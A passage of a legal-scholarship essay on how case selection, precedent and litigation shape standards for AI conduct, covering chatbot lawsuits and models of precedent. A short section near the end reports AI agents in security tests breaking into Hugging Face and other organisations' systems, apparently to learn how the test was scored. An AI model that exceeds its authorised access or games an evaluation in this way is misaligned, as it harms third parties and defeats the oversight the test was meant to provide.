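Even if the disputes that reached court were a fair sample, making law one case at a time would still cause problems. Holmes praised the common law in 1870 because it "decides the case first and determines the principle afterwards". Defenders of this method usually argue that a real dispute shows the judge how a ruling will affect real people. Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, suspects that the facts of a dispute mislead the judge more than they inform when that dispute is unlike the others the ruling will govern.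 He thinks the danger is greater for precise rules but also affects standards, because even a reason given for a decision applies beyond the case at hand.

*The Trouble with Cases* (Schauer and Zeckhauser, 2011) attributes the distortion to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily an example comes to mind. Someone who has just heard of a fatal rattlesnake bite will probably overestimate how many people die that way compared with bee stings. Likewise, a judge who has spent weeks on one dispute may take it as typical. The parties have little reason to correct her, and an appeal court has no staff to survey similar disputes. Litigation also tends to bring up unusual cases, so she may be generalising from an odd example.

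The mistake is easy to make when applying a reasonableness standard to an AI agent. Suppose the shop's agent answers 10,000 battery questions without checking the product data and gets 20 wrong. Whether skipping the check was reasonable depends on the 0.2 percent error rate, the harm per error and the cost of checking, but a court sees only one of the wrong answers. Depoorter and Rubin report experiments in which judges showed hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more foreseeable than it was, which would make skipping the check look even worse. The agent's logs could supply the 9,980 correct answers if either side has a reason to produce them.

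Schauer and Zeckhauser stress that statutes and regulations, too, often respond to one notorious event, so moving rulemaking out of the courts would not by itself solve the problem. In *Judges as Rulemakers*, a reply to Schauer, Emily Sherwin finds his account of the risks very persuasive but suggests that his overall verdict on the common law may be too severe.

### Each decision as one point on a map

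Callander and Clark (2017), in *Precedent and Doctrine in a Complicated World*, ask how much a single decision reveals about similar cases. Their example is the American constitutional ban on "unreasonable" searches. Judges can roughly arrange searches by their facts along a horizontal axis. The vertical axis measures how acceptable each search is, and zero is the point where a judge would switch from permitting searches to excluding them. The line connecting facts to outcomes is unknown, and they model it as a Brownian motion, a path that moves up and down at random around a steady trend. Similar facts usually lead to similar outcomes, but never with certainty.

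When the higher court hears a case, it learns the exact height of the line at that point and publishes it as a precedent. Lower courts see only the published points. For a case with facts p between precedents at l and r, whose outcomes were a and b, their best estimate lies on the straight line joining the two, and the variance measures how far the truth may stray from it:

expected outcome = a + (b − a)(p − l)/(r − l)

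variance = σ²(p − l)(r − p)/(r − l)

Here σ² sets how sharply the law varies between similar cases. The model implies that a lower court should use the nearest precedent on each side of a new case and ignore the others, much as lawyers do when they reason by analogy. Suppose σ² is 1, a search at position 0 scored 2, and a search at position 10 scored −4.

| Position of new case | Expected outcome | Standard deviation | Lower court's ruling | Chance the ruling is wrong |
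|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.9 | permit | 7% |
| 3.3 | 0 | 1.5 | either | 50% |
| 5 | −1 | 1.6 | exclude | 26% |
| 7 | −2.2 | 1.4 | exclude | 6% |
| 9 | −3.4 | 0.9 | exclude | under 0.1% |

The closest call is at 3.3, and the most uncertain outcome is at 5, midway between the precedents. Callander and Clark prove that the higher court should hear a case strictly between those two positions. The court can already guess which way such a case will go, but the exact outcome helps lower courts decide many nearby cases that the higher court will never hear. This is a reason to doubt that close calls are always the most informative, although the best case in this example is near one.

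A lower court can also make errors when two precedents agree. If the searches at 0 and 10 had both scored 2, the court would permit every search between them, and at position 5 it would be wrong about 10 percent of the time. A later decision that exposed such an error would create an exception with a boundary on each side. In the model, doctrine can become more complicated in this way but never simpler.

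Beyond the outermost precedent, only one decision constrains the estimate, so uncertainty grows with distance. At 25 units beyond it, the standard deviation is 5, about three times the largest value in the table. An AI agent that bargains with another company's agent over thousands of small refunds may be far beyond any decision on bargaining between people.

Hearing a case takes some of the higher court's resources, and in the model the court always eventually stops because no remaining case is worth hearing. The law in that area then stays incomplete, though new kinds of conduct can lead the court to hear cases there again. Callander and Clark suggest this is why Maine's courts returned in the 1980s to a 1647 colonial ordinance on beach ownership, since hardly anybody had used beaches for leisure when the older cases arose.

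This theory is more favorable to standards than the theories of biased selection, since it shows how a few decisions can guide many others. That is partly because it assumes that the higher court always sees the true outcome, that all judges want the same thing, and that the court may hear any case it likes. Real courts can choose only from the disputes that people bring.

### Seven chosen cases or a hundred random ones

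A simpler calculation shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Suppose conduct is scored from 0 (very careful) to 1 (very careless), every ruling is correct, and the aim is to locate the decision line to within 0.01.

The line lies somewhere between the most careless conduct that a court has found lawful and the most careful conduct it has found unlawful. If cases arrive at random points on the scale, then with 100 cases the average distance from the line to the nearest case on each side is about 0.01. It takes about 370 cases to be 95 percent sure that both are that close.

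Choosing the cases takes far fewer rulings than drawing them at random. The first ruling concerns conduct at 0.5. If it is lawful, the line lies above 0.5 and the next ruling concerns 0.75; if not, the next concerns 0.25. Each ruling halves the remaining range, so after seven the range is 1/128, or about 0.008. Ten rulings would bring it below 0.001, while random cases would need to number on the order of 1,000 to reach that precision. Computer scientists call this general approach active learning, in which a program gets labels only for the examples from which it will learn most.

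If close cases go to trial and easy ones settle, as Priest and Klein's model implies, courts get some of this benefit automatically. Suppose that tried disputes fall at random within a band that contains the legal line and is a tenth as wide as the whole scale. Ten of them then locate the line about as well as 100 disputes scattered over the whole scale. On this argument, the rarity of trials is less alarming than it seems, because a court that judged a hundred flagrant lies about batteries would learn almost nothing about where permissible exaggeration ends.

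The calculation assumed that every ruling is correct, but judges are most likely to disagree in close cases. If each ruling has a 90 percent chance of being correct, the chance that all seven are correct is only 48 percent. Using the majority of three independent rulings at each step raises that to 82 percent but requires 21 cases. Early mistakes do the most damage. If the line is at 0.3 and the first court wrongly finds conduct at 0.5 lawful, every later step searches between 0.5 and 1, and the answer is off by at least 0.2. A later court that feels bound by the first decision is unlikely to discover the mistake.

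Mistakes very near the line do less harm because they move the estimate only slightly, but correcting them takes many rulings. If judges get the answer right 55 percent of the time, it would take about 270 rulings on the same conduct to be 95 percent sure that the majority was right. Negligence law may be especially prone to these mistakes, if Waldfogel is right that trial outcomes are least predictable in injury cases.

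Litigants do not search systematically for the legal limit either. Nobody arranges for the next dispute to fall halfway between the last two, and a defendant who expects a case to set an unfavorable precedent can settle it. If shops settle whenever they expect to lose, most rulings will concern lawful conduct. If shops won ten cases, and the most exaggerated claim among them overstated battery life by 15 percent, the rulings would show that a 15 percent overstatement can be lawful but leave open whether a 20 percent one can.

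Conduct also varies in more than one way. A claim about a battery may come with or without a warning, in answer to a direct question or unprompted, to a novice or an expert, about a cheap product or an expensive one, and before or after the sale. These five differences make 32 combinations. If each combination had its own decision line, and each line needed seven perfect rulings, the total would be 224 rulings. Analogies between combinations reduce that number, but they assume that the lines are related.

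### Conduct without a label

Some combinations never produce a dispute, so no court rules on whether they are lawful. In 2017 Himabindu Lakkaraju, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues called the general difficulty the selective labels problem, in which the right answer is known only for cases that someone chose to examine. Their leading example was bail. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the records show whether he came back to court. No such record exists for defendants kept in jail, so a program that predicts who will return cannot be tested on them. Estimating what they would have done from released defendants with similar files may fail, because the judge may have acted on something the files omit.

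Their partial solution relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose that cases reach judges at random, that a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and that a strict judge releases 80. The program picks ten more people to detain from the lenient judge's 90, whose results are all known, so nobody has to guess what jailed defendants would have done. If fewer of the remaining 80 failed to return than of the strict judge's 80, the program chose better than the strict judge did.

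Courts that assign cases to judges at random could support similar comparisons of rulings. Selection bias is harder to correct across decided cases as a whole, because thousands of victims, lawyers and insurers choose which conduct courts examine, and incidents do not reach them at random. If they sue more readily in some places than in others, researchers might learn from the places with more lawsuits. But court opinions contain no labels for conduct that never leads to a lawsuit anywhere. A developer who trains an AI system on these opinions cannot tell from its accuracy on them how well it judges such conduct.

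### Asking what a court would decide

Supporters of legal standards can answer that the label does not need to exist. Holmes described the law as a prediction of what courts will do in the 1897 essay that introduced the "bad man". On that view, a standard also covers conduct that no court has ruled on, because a lawyer, or an AI agent of the kind that O'Keefe and colleagues propose, can always ask how a court would rule.

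This is a good reply to the claim that standards give no guidance on most conduct, but it does not show that the predictions are accurate. Researchers can check predictions only against cases that courts decided. Alexander's *Litigation Outcome Prediction, Access to Justice, and Legal Endogeneity* reviews attempts to forecast civil cases by computer. One study predicted the outcomes of motions in state trial courts with 64 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 50 percent. Another, of the French Supreme Court, reported a score of 98 percent. Alexander warns that some of the best results come from giving the program the court's own account of the facts, which a judge or clerk often writes knowing how the case will end. Today's language models may do much better than these older systems, but their scores would still measure performance only on decided cases.

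Callander and Clark's model suggests when such predictions can be trusted. Between two nearby precedents, the estimate is good and its uncertainty can be calculated. Far beyond the last precedent, the estimate depends on a theory of where the law is heading, and a wrong theory could produce confident errors. An agent might therefore report its best guess along with the question's distance from the nearest precedent, and ask a person when that distance is large.

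It is also unclear which court the agent should imagine. If plaintiffs take marginal claims to sympathetic judges, an agent trained on the results will predict those judges' views, not the views of judges in general. A judge on a final court of appeal cannot use the method, because a prediction of her own ruling gives her no reason to rule that way. Someone has to work out what reasonable care means without relying on prediction, and the agent only reproduces their answer.

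In the essay that Alexander uses against prediction tools, Holmes tells of a Vermont justice of the peace who heard one farmer's suit against another for breaking a churn. The justice looked through the statutes, found nothing about churns, and gave judgment for the defendant. A system that treats a missing precedent as permission would make the same mistake whenever a new kind of case came up.

### Frequent conduct and the case for rules

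In 1992, the legal economist Louis Kaplow gave a reason not to rely on such guesses for common activities. A rule costs more to write than a standard, because somebody must work out its content in advance, but it costs less to follow and enforce. Under a standard, everyone who wants to comply must work out what it requires or pay for advice, and courts must interpret it when disputes arise. Because these costs recur while a rule's content only has to be worked out once, the case for a rule is stronger the more often a kind of conduct occurs.

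Suppose a rule on battery claims costs a million dollars more to prepare than a standard, but checking a reply against the rule costs 10 cents, while judging whether it is "reasonable" costs 5 dollars. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 204,000 replies. A national retailer's AI agent could send that many within weeks, but a village shopkeeper never would. By Kaplow's reasoning, conduct that AI systems repeat millions of times is poorly suited to an open-ended standard.

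The same technology weakens the argument, because if a language model can assess a reply under the standard for 11 cents, the rule saves one cent per reply and takes 100 million replies to pay for itself. Cheap assessment helps only if it is accurate, which is hard to establish with so few labels. Kaplow's argument also concerns how often the same kind of situation recurs. Ten million replies may answer a few thousand questions that customers ask constantly and a very large number that come up once. Rules suit the first group, but writing one for every question in the second would waste most of the effort.

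*Scope and precedent* (Clark, 2015) models a related choice for the United States Supreme Court, between a precise rule that controls few cases and a looser one that reaches more cases with less certain results. Writing a precise rule also requires knowing the range of conduct it will cover. Schauer and Zeckhauser give the example of a ban on using phones while driving. To write one, a policymaker would need to know how many drivers use phones, how they use them, and how many crashes result. Court opinions cannot provide such a survey, but an AI agent's logs come close to one for its own conduct. Rules for frequent AI conduct could therefore draw on better evidence than judges usually have, if the companies holding the logs disclose them.

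### Predictions that change the next case

Prediction can also affect which cases courts get to decide. Alexander asks what would happen if lawyers used perfect forecasting tools to choose clients. Her example is *Elisa B. v. Superior Court*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 2005. Emily B. sought child support from her former partner Elisa for twins that Emily had conceived by artificial insemination while they were together. The governing statute referred to a mother and a father, and no California court had decided such a case. The judges ordered Elisa to pay, reasoning from disputes about fathers who were not biological parents and about a woman who had raised her half-brother.

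Alexander doubts that a program would have forecast this result, partly because she thought machines were poor at reasoning by analogy. Machines may have improved since then, but her wider worry would still apply, because any tool that learns from past outcomes will tend to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Lawyers who follow the scores would turn away clients with such claims, and courts would receive fewer of the new facts and arguments that change case law.

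Lawyers did something like this before they had the tools. Alexander and two colleagues found that employment lawyers who were pessimistic about discrimination claims had moved towards wage claims, which were easier to prove, and that even people with good discrimination claims then struggled to find a lawyer. Better forecasts could also have the opposite effect. A firm with a reliable supply of safe cases can take a risk on an unusual one, and a program might identify a promising kind of claim that lawyers had overlooked. Alexander calls the net effect an open empirical question.

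An AI agent that obeys its own predictions would strengthen the feedback loop further, because it would also prevent disputes from arising. Suppose an early decision wrongly holds a shop liable for an honest estimate of battery life that carried a clear warning. Agents everywhere learn from the opinion and stop giving estimates, so no customer can sue over one and no shop can ask a court to reconsider. The mistake that a search by halves would carry forward becomes permanent, and the agents' predictions look accurate because no case contradicts them.

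Alexander suggests giving extra weight in training to successful claims that were new when lawyers brought them, never rejecting a client on a program's output alone, and having government agencies bring the kinds of cases that private lawyers neglect. The last idea fits the learning argument best, since an agency could look for disputes where predictions are least certain. But American federal courts decide only actual disputes between opposing parties, so an agency could not ask a judge a hypothetical question. Somebody would first have to give a customer the estimate that the predictions discourage.

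## The record of disputes over AI systems so far

Only a tiny fraction of what AI systems do has led to a court case, and judges have decided few of those cases on the merits. OpenAI put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 paper by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, some of them OpenAI employees, reported that 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would send about 31 billion a week. Some people send far more than the average. In a lawsuit covered in IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, a woman's parents say that her ChatGPT activity reached 10,761 messages in one month, about 360 a day.

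An AI agent may take dozens of steps after a single instruction, so messages leave out much of what it does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has reported about 30,000 agents running at once on just one of its internal platforms.

Most of this activity is harmless. Nobody has measured how often a ChatGPT message does harm that the law recognises. If the rate were, for illustration, one in a million, ChatGPT's 31 billion messages a week would produce about 185 such incidents an hour. In under two hours, the total would pass the 347 cases in the largest recent count of American AI cases.

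### Two collections of cases

Raghupathi, Saharia and Kulkarni (2025) reported that count in *Identifying Key Issues in Artificial Intelligence Litigation*. They searched Westlaw, a commercial legal database, for terms such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "algorithm", and found 661 documents from federal and state courts. They discarded 62 that had little to do with AI and 252 that duplicated another record, such as an appeal in the same dispute. They describe the result as litigation through 2024, but last ran the search in December 2025.

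| Issue | Cases | Share of the 347 |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and data breaches | 116 | 33.4% |
| Intellectual property | 61 | 17.6% |
| Exaggerated claims about AI | 59 | 17.0% |
| Criminal justice | 37 | 10.7% |
| Employment automation | 33 | 9.5% |
| Privacy and surveillance | 31 | 8.9% |
| Platform accountability | 21 | 6.1% |
| Algorithmic bias | 19 | 5.5% |
| Government use of AI | 6 | 1.7% |

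The rows add up to 383, so some cases must have more than one label. Raghupathi and colleagues see a mismatch between the litigation and the debate on AI ethics, which concentrates on fairness and transparency. They want regulation to be based on the problems documented in the cases, and they criticise databases of AI incidents for depending on press coverage.

Litigation depends just as heavily on who finds out and who sues. American states require companies to notify people whose data has leaked, so victims learn what happened, and a lawyer can gather thousands of them into one suit. A job applicant rejected by an algorithm usually gets no explanation. Miller and Sarat found that most people who suspect discrimination never complain. The 19 bias cases could therefore have arisen whether biased systems are rare or widespread. The 116 security cases may also include some in which AI played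 only a small part, since a keyword search can match cases that merely mention AI and the screening relied on the researchers' judgment.

Assunção's *Beyond Regulation* (2025) uses a different sample of 500 cases from 39 countries and other jurisdictions, including rulings by data protection authorities and administrative tribunals as well as courts. She classified the cases by hand and included only those in which AI played a direct or significant part. The largest group, with 92 cases, concerns the legal profession. Another 56 cases concern intellectual property, and 49 concern the use of AI in public administration.

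The first group grew from three cases in 2021 to 32 in 2024. In one, a Brazilian lawyer filed a petition citing 43 precedents that a language model had made up. Lawyers are probably not the most careless users of AI, but when they rely on an invented precedent, it goes to a judge, who can punish them immediately. The ten filters between the battery buyer and a published opinion therefore have little effect on these cases.

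Another difficulty in administrative cases is that a court may review an official's decision without examining how software contributed to it. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an applicant challenged a visa refusal that officials had reached with the help of a software tool called Chinook. The court upheld the refusal because a human officer had made the final decision.

Both collections show where AI has led to legal conflict. Neither measures how often a court has decided whether an AI system's conduct met a standard such as reasonable care, and such decisions are hard to find.

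### Two rulings on chatbots and reasonable care

One case closely resembles the dispute over the battery pack. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could book at once and claim the discount within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after the journey. Moffatt refused Air Canada's offer of a 200-dollar coupon and went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and awarded him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

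Moffatt had kept a screenshot, the tribunal was cheap to use without a lawyer, and it publishes its reasons. But its decisions do not bind other courts. The case was also clear under any plausible standard, because the chatbot contradicted the airline's own web page. The tribunal therefore did not need to decide how much checking would have been enough.

The other ruling favoured the developer. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzlement. The journalist neither believed nor published the claim, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ended the case without a trial. One of her reasons was that Walters had not shown negligence. OpenAI had produced evidence of its efforts to reduce such errors, and it warned users about them. She thought that treating every error as negligent would make the company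 liable however careful it had been.

That reasoning is sensible up to a point, since a system that answers billions of messages will make mistakes whatever precautions are taken. But the evidence that the company had been careful came largely from the company itself, much as Edelman found that judges accepted employers' own procedures as proof of compliance. Much AI conduct falls between the two cases, in which an airline was found careless when its chatbot misstated its fares, and a developer was not shown to be careless when its general-purpose chatbot invented a lawsuit.

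### The Character.AI settlements

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities and fictional characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide earlier that year after forming a deep attachment to the app's chatbots. According to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*, Garcia alleged that the company had not built in proper safeguards and had responded inadequately when her son began to express thoughts of self-harm.

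In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss Garcia's suit. The defendants had argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), she accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but was not prepared to hold that the output was speech. The ruling took Garcia's allegations as true and did not decide what a careful company would have done.

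Lawyers have disagreed even about the narrower points. Under American law, a maker is liable for defects in a product but usually not in a service, so much depends on whether a chatbot is a product or a service. National Law Review reports that the court treated the chatbot as a product because Garcia's claims concerned its design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written for companies defending such suits, says the question remained open. Both descriptions can be fair because the court ruled before anyone had produced evidence, but an AI system trained on such commentary would see two different summaries of the same decision.

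In January 2026 the defendants settled Garcia's case and four others, from New York, Colorado and Texas, on undisclosed terms. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented the plaintiffs in all five, said it had settled in principle every claim it had brought against Character.AI over harm to children, according to Legal Newsline. Judge Conway dismissed Garcia's case, and no court ever ruled on whether the company had taken reasonable care.

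A later case against the company is now less likely to produce that ruling. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, and in the United States a bankruptcy filing automatically halts most lawsuits against the debtor. The app had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the L.A. Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that the company blamed its bankruptcy on lawsuits, official investigations, the cost of staff and computing, and a business that never made money. It was losing eight to nine million dollars a month. Representatives of 41 states objected to the planned sale of its assets, but the bankruptcy judge let the process continue and expected the company to return on 30 November for final approval.

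### The suits against OpenAI

OpenAI faces more cases, and they have lasted longer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. In its reply, quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, OpenAI blamed any harm on Adam's "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product. By February 2026, an order in a San Francisco court had coordinated twelve such suits before one judge.

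The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes the eight cases in the request for coordination. Five are wrongful-death claims. Four use negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking certain laws counts as carelessness. The law in question is California's ban on deliberately helping or encouraging a suicide. Under this doctrine, lawyers can argue the narrower question of whether OpenAI broke a particular rule, rather than the open question of what a reasonable developer would do. But it also raises a harder question about state of mind, because a court would have to decide what deliberate help means when software produced the words.

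Some of the litigation has concerned only procedure. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025, and both estates blame ChatGPT for feeding his delusions. Her estate sued in state court and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, refused to dismiss the federal suit merely because the state suit existed, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others was not necessarily the same question as whether it encouraged self-harm. Two courts may therefore assess the same conversations and could reach different conclusions.

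The number of suits rose quickly in the autumn. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general announced cases against OpenAI on 14 October, and that private plaintiffs filed five more complaints the same week. Three of the private suits came from Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that also works on social media. The states filed separately but share lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, so their cases add little variety to the disputes that courts will see. But if the cases stay separate and don't settle, they could show how far different courts agree on what the law requires.

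Bowen Wan's parents sued OpenAI on 27 October over the death of their daughter, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February after she stopped taking her medicine. They allege that ChatGPT planned the withdrawal and advised her to hide it from her doctors. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, their lawyers rely on the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rulebook for how its models should behave. The Model Spec forbids reproducing copyrighted text even if the user asks for it, but gives its guidance on medical advice less authority. The lawyers argue that OpenAI knew how to impose a hard limit and chose to protect publishers with one but not patients.

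OpenAI calls the death heartbreaking and says it has retired the model Wan used. The allegations are unproven, and the medical findings do not establish that the chatbot caused her death. If the argument succeeds, a company's own policy will become a standard for judging its fault, whereas in the cases Edelman studied it served as a defence. Developers could respond by writing stricter limits or publishing vaguer rulebooks.

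OpenAI continues to contest whether product law applies to ChatGPT at all. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that in October the company asked a Florida court to dismiss three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, partly on the ground that ChatGPT is not a product. Late in the year, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families in the coordinated cases were still fighting over whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

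OpenAI faced a jury in 2026 in a dispute about its own business, Elon Musk's lawsuit over its move towards a for-profit structure. In May, nine jurors in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026). A second jury trial, over an antitrust claim by his companies, is due in March 2027. Apple was a defendant in that case until it settled on confidential terms.

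### The authors' case against Anthropic

Courts have said more about AI in copyright cases, where they have applied an open-ended standard. American law permits "fair use" of protected work, and judges weigh several factors to decide what is fair. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled on a suit by authors whose books Anthropic had used to train Claude. He held that the training was fair use, as was scanning printed books the company had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

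Anthropic then faced a trial over the pirated copies in a class action covering about 480,000 works. A court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant deliberately infringed, so Anthropic could in theory have owed about $72 billion. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

This settlement came after a reasoned opinion, whereas the Garcia settlement came before one. Later judges can read Alsup's views on training on books, along with Judge Vince Chhabria's opinion in a similar case, which he decided for Meta in the same district two days later. Chhabria ruled for the company because the authors had argued their case badly, and he thought that training on protected books without permission would often be unlawful. Two reasoned opinions that disagree are more useful for working out where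 courts will draw the line than five confidential settlements.

Money explains much of the difference. Copyright law sets damages for each work, even if the author cannot prove a loss, and a lawyer can multiply that amount by the size of the class. The law sets no such amount for a wrong answer about a battery pack or a fridge.

### Arbitration and the people who never accepted the terms

Terms of service keep some disputes out of court. The terms OpenAI published for American users in December 2024 sent most claims to private arbitration and ruled out class actions. They made an exception for small claims and gave new users 30 days to opt out. California requires arbitration companies to publish basic data on their consumer cases, including who won and how much, but the data do not include the reasons for the decisions.

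Arbitration clauses do not always keep disputes out of court. In September 2026 Microsoft failed to force ChatGPT users into arbitration over claims that it had made OpenAI depend on its cloud computing, though it did persuade the judge to dismiss the proposed class's antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Minors can often get out of a contract they accepted, but their families may have to dispute it first. One mother told a US Senate committee in September 2025 that Character.AI had pushed her family into arbitration based on terms her son had accepted at 15, which she said limited the company's liability to $100. The company denied ever claiming that limit in her case.

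Arbitration clauses may help explain who appears in the cases described so far. Authors had their books copied whether or not they had accepted a chatbot's terms. Someone else was using ChatGPT when it made up the embezzlement claim about Walters, the state attorneys general act for the public, and parents who sue over a death can argue that they never agreed to the terms. An adult who took a chatbot's bad advice about her own tax return would have a much harder time getting before a judge. If this pattern holds, published AI law will grow fastest around harm to outsiders and children, and slowest around ordinary conversations between chatbots and adult customers.

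### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that summer that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests it had set up wrongly.

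None of these incidents seems to have produced a judgment. The public learned of them from the companies' own reports, outside investigators such as METR, and officials. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, is examining OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, although Axios reported that its investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

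Investigators can examine more evidence than a court. METR studied a group of agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, whereas a judge would see the extracts that the two sides chose. METR's report explains what happened, but METR has no authority to rule on whether anyone broke the law. The main American computer-crime statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access without authorisation, and nobody has had to argue in court whose intention counts when an AI agent does so. A negligence claim would avoid that problem because it would depend on whether a careful company would have sealed off the test.

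The facts would suit such a claim unusually well, because the harm was plain and the logs exist. But a firm that hosts models for the whole AI industry expects to keep dealing with the companies whose agents broke in, so it may be as reluctant to sue them as Ellickson's ranchers were to sue their neighbours.

### Who steers the law on AI

The law professor Alicia Solow-Niederman saw early that the choice of disputes would matter. In *Do Cases Generate Bad AI Law?* (2024), she argues that courts are already regulating AI through private suits, and that lawmakers have failed to recognise this as regulation. Lawsuits determine who can seek a remedy, where, and which injuries count as harm. She examined the fourteen private suits over generative AI pending in American courts at the start of October 2023. Many came from established authors, artists or large companies, and all but three were in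 the Northern District of California, where many technology companies have their headquarters.

She first considers Schauer's worry about odd facts. Getty Images, a photo agency, sued the maker of an image generator. Its complaint included a generated football picture with distorted limbs and a smeared Getty watermark. A judge might react to the ugliness of the image and then announce a rule that covers every image generator, though the ugliness has little to do with whether copying photographs for training is lawful.

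Her second worry is that early decisions have too much influence, both on later judges and on companies that treat them as permission or prohibition. Her example is Section 230, the statute that shields American websites from liability for what their users post. Congress wrote it in response to two early state cases, and courts still follow one appeal court's interpretation from the 1990s. Meanwhile, some kinds of harm get little recognition in court. In a suit over an AI coding tool, a judge dismissed the privacy claims because the plaintiffs had not identified the specific sensitive information at issue.

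Solow-Niederman still sees a role for courts in disputes over AI. A lawsuit gives a court a specific injury to consider instead of speculation, and it can force companies to reveal information or decide what to give up to avoid revealing it. When Walters first sued, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to name every member of its corporate entity before the case could stay in federal court. OpenAI let the case return to state court instead. Solow-Niederman recommends making it easier for more kinds of people to sue, so that no single case dominates, and suggests that judges write narrow rulings when they face a new technology.

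In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas rejected the fair-use defence of a company that had used Thomson Reuters's legal summaries to train a rival search engine. One commentator had feared that the case would determine how courts treated chatbots, but Bibas pointed out that only non-generative AI was before him.

Since Solow-Niederman wrote, bereaved families and state governments have joined novelists and photo agencies as plaintiffs. The geography has changed less, because the coordinated ChatGPT cases are in San Francisco. A few law firms and advocacy groups bring many of the suits, and the families have lawyers because these groups choose to work on harm to young people. The selection she described continues, but it now depends partly on which causes lawyers take up and less on plaintiffs' wealth.

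A defender of the courts can reply that rare and unrepresentative cases still change what companies do. Character.AI announced in the autumn of 2025 that users under 18 could no longer hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. No court had ordered the change, though Conway had refused to dismiss Garcia's suit a few months earlier. Duffy reports that OpenAI also added protections for young users after families sued. The L.A. Times credits the lawsuits with prompting California politicians to pass new laws on chatbots. The companies acted on allegations, before any judgment, and their changes affected millions of users who will never sue.

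The timing fits the reply, but journalists, legislators and child-safety groups were also pressing the companies over the same deaths, and no one has isolated the effect of the lawsuits as Johnson did for OSHA's press releases. Even if the reply is right, much of Solow-Niederman's argument stands. Companies changed how their products treat teenagers because teenagers were the subject of the suits, and an adult with epilepsy who asked about her medicine got no comparable protection.

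Other developers also cannot easily tell how far they must go. When the Character.AI cases settled, the plaintiffs' lawyers praised the company's "innovative and decisive steps" and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar standards. If enough developers do, a future judge deciding what reasonable care requires of a chatbot may treat those measures as industry custom, even though only the parties to a confidential agreement had approved them.

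## Experiments that judge AI conduct by standards and past cases

Courts have ruled on too little AI conduct for researchers to check methods of applying legal standards against those rulings. Researchers have instead used judgments from Reddit moderators, survey respondents, paid annotators and other AI models. Their experiments can show whether people and machines apply a standard consistently to new conduct and whether past decisions help them do so, but they do not test whether a court would agree.

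### Past decisions or written rules

Moderators of Reddit's discussion groups remove comments under rules that leave much to judgment. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested whether people and language models make these decisions better when they work from past decisions instead of written rules. In their method, first circulated in 2023, a program finds the 15 past comments closest in meaning to each new comment. A person or a model marks which of these apply as precedents, and a fixed procedure combines the decisions on those precedents into a decision on the new comment. For comparison, other people and the same kind of model decided from the group's written rules.

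The test covered three Reddit communities and a second task, rating the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. The ratings had to match those of two groups of readers. Both groups had seen toxic posts online, but only one had been a target of them. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the precedents added over the written rules.

| Community or group | People | Language models |
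|---|---|---|
| Readers who had seen toxic posts | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Readers who had also been targets | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Coronavirus (Reddit) | +23.3 | +23.9 |
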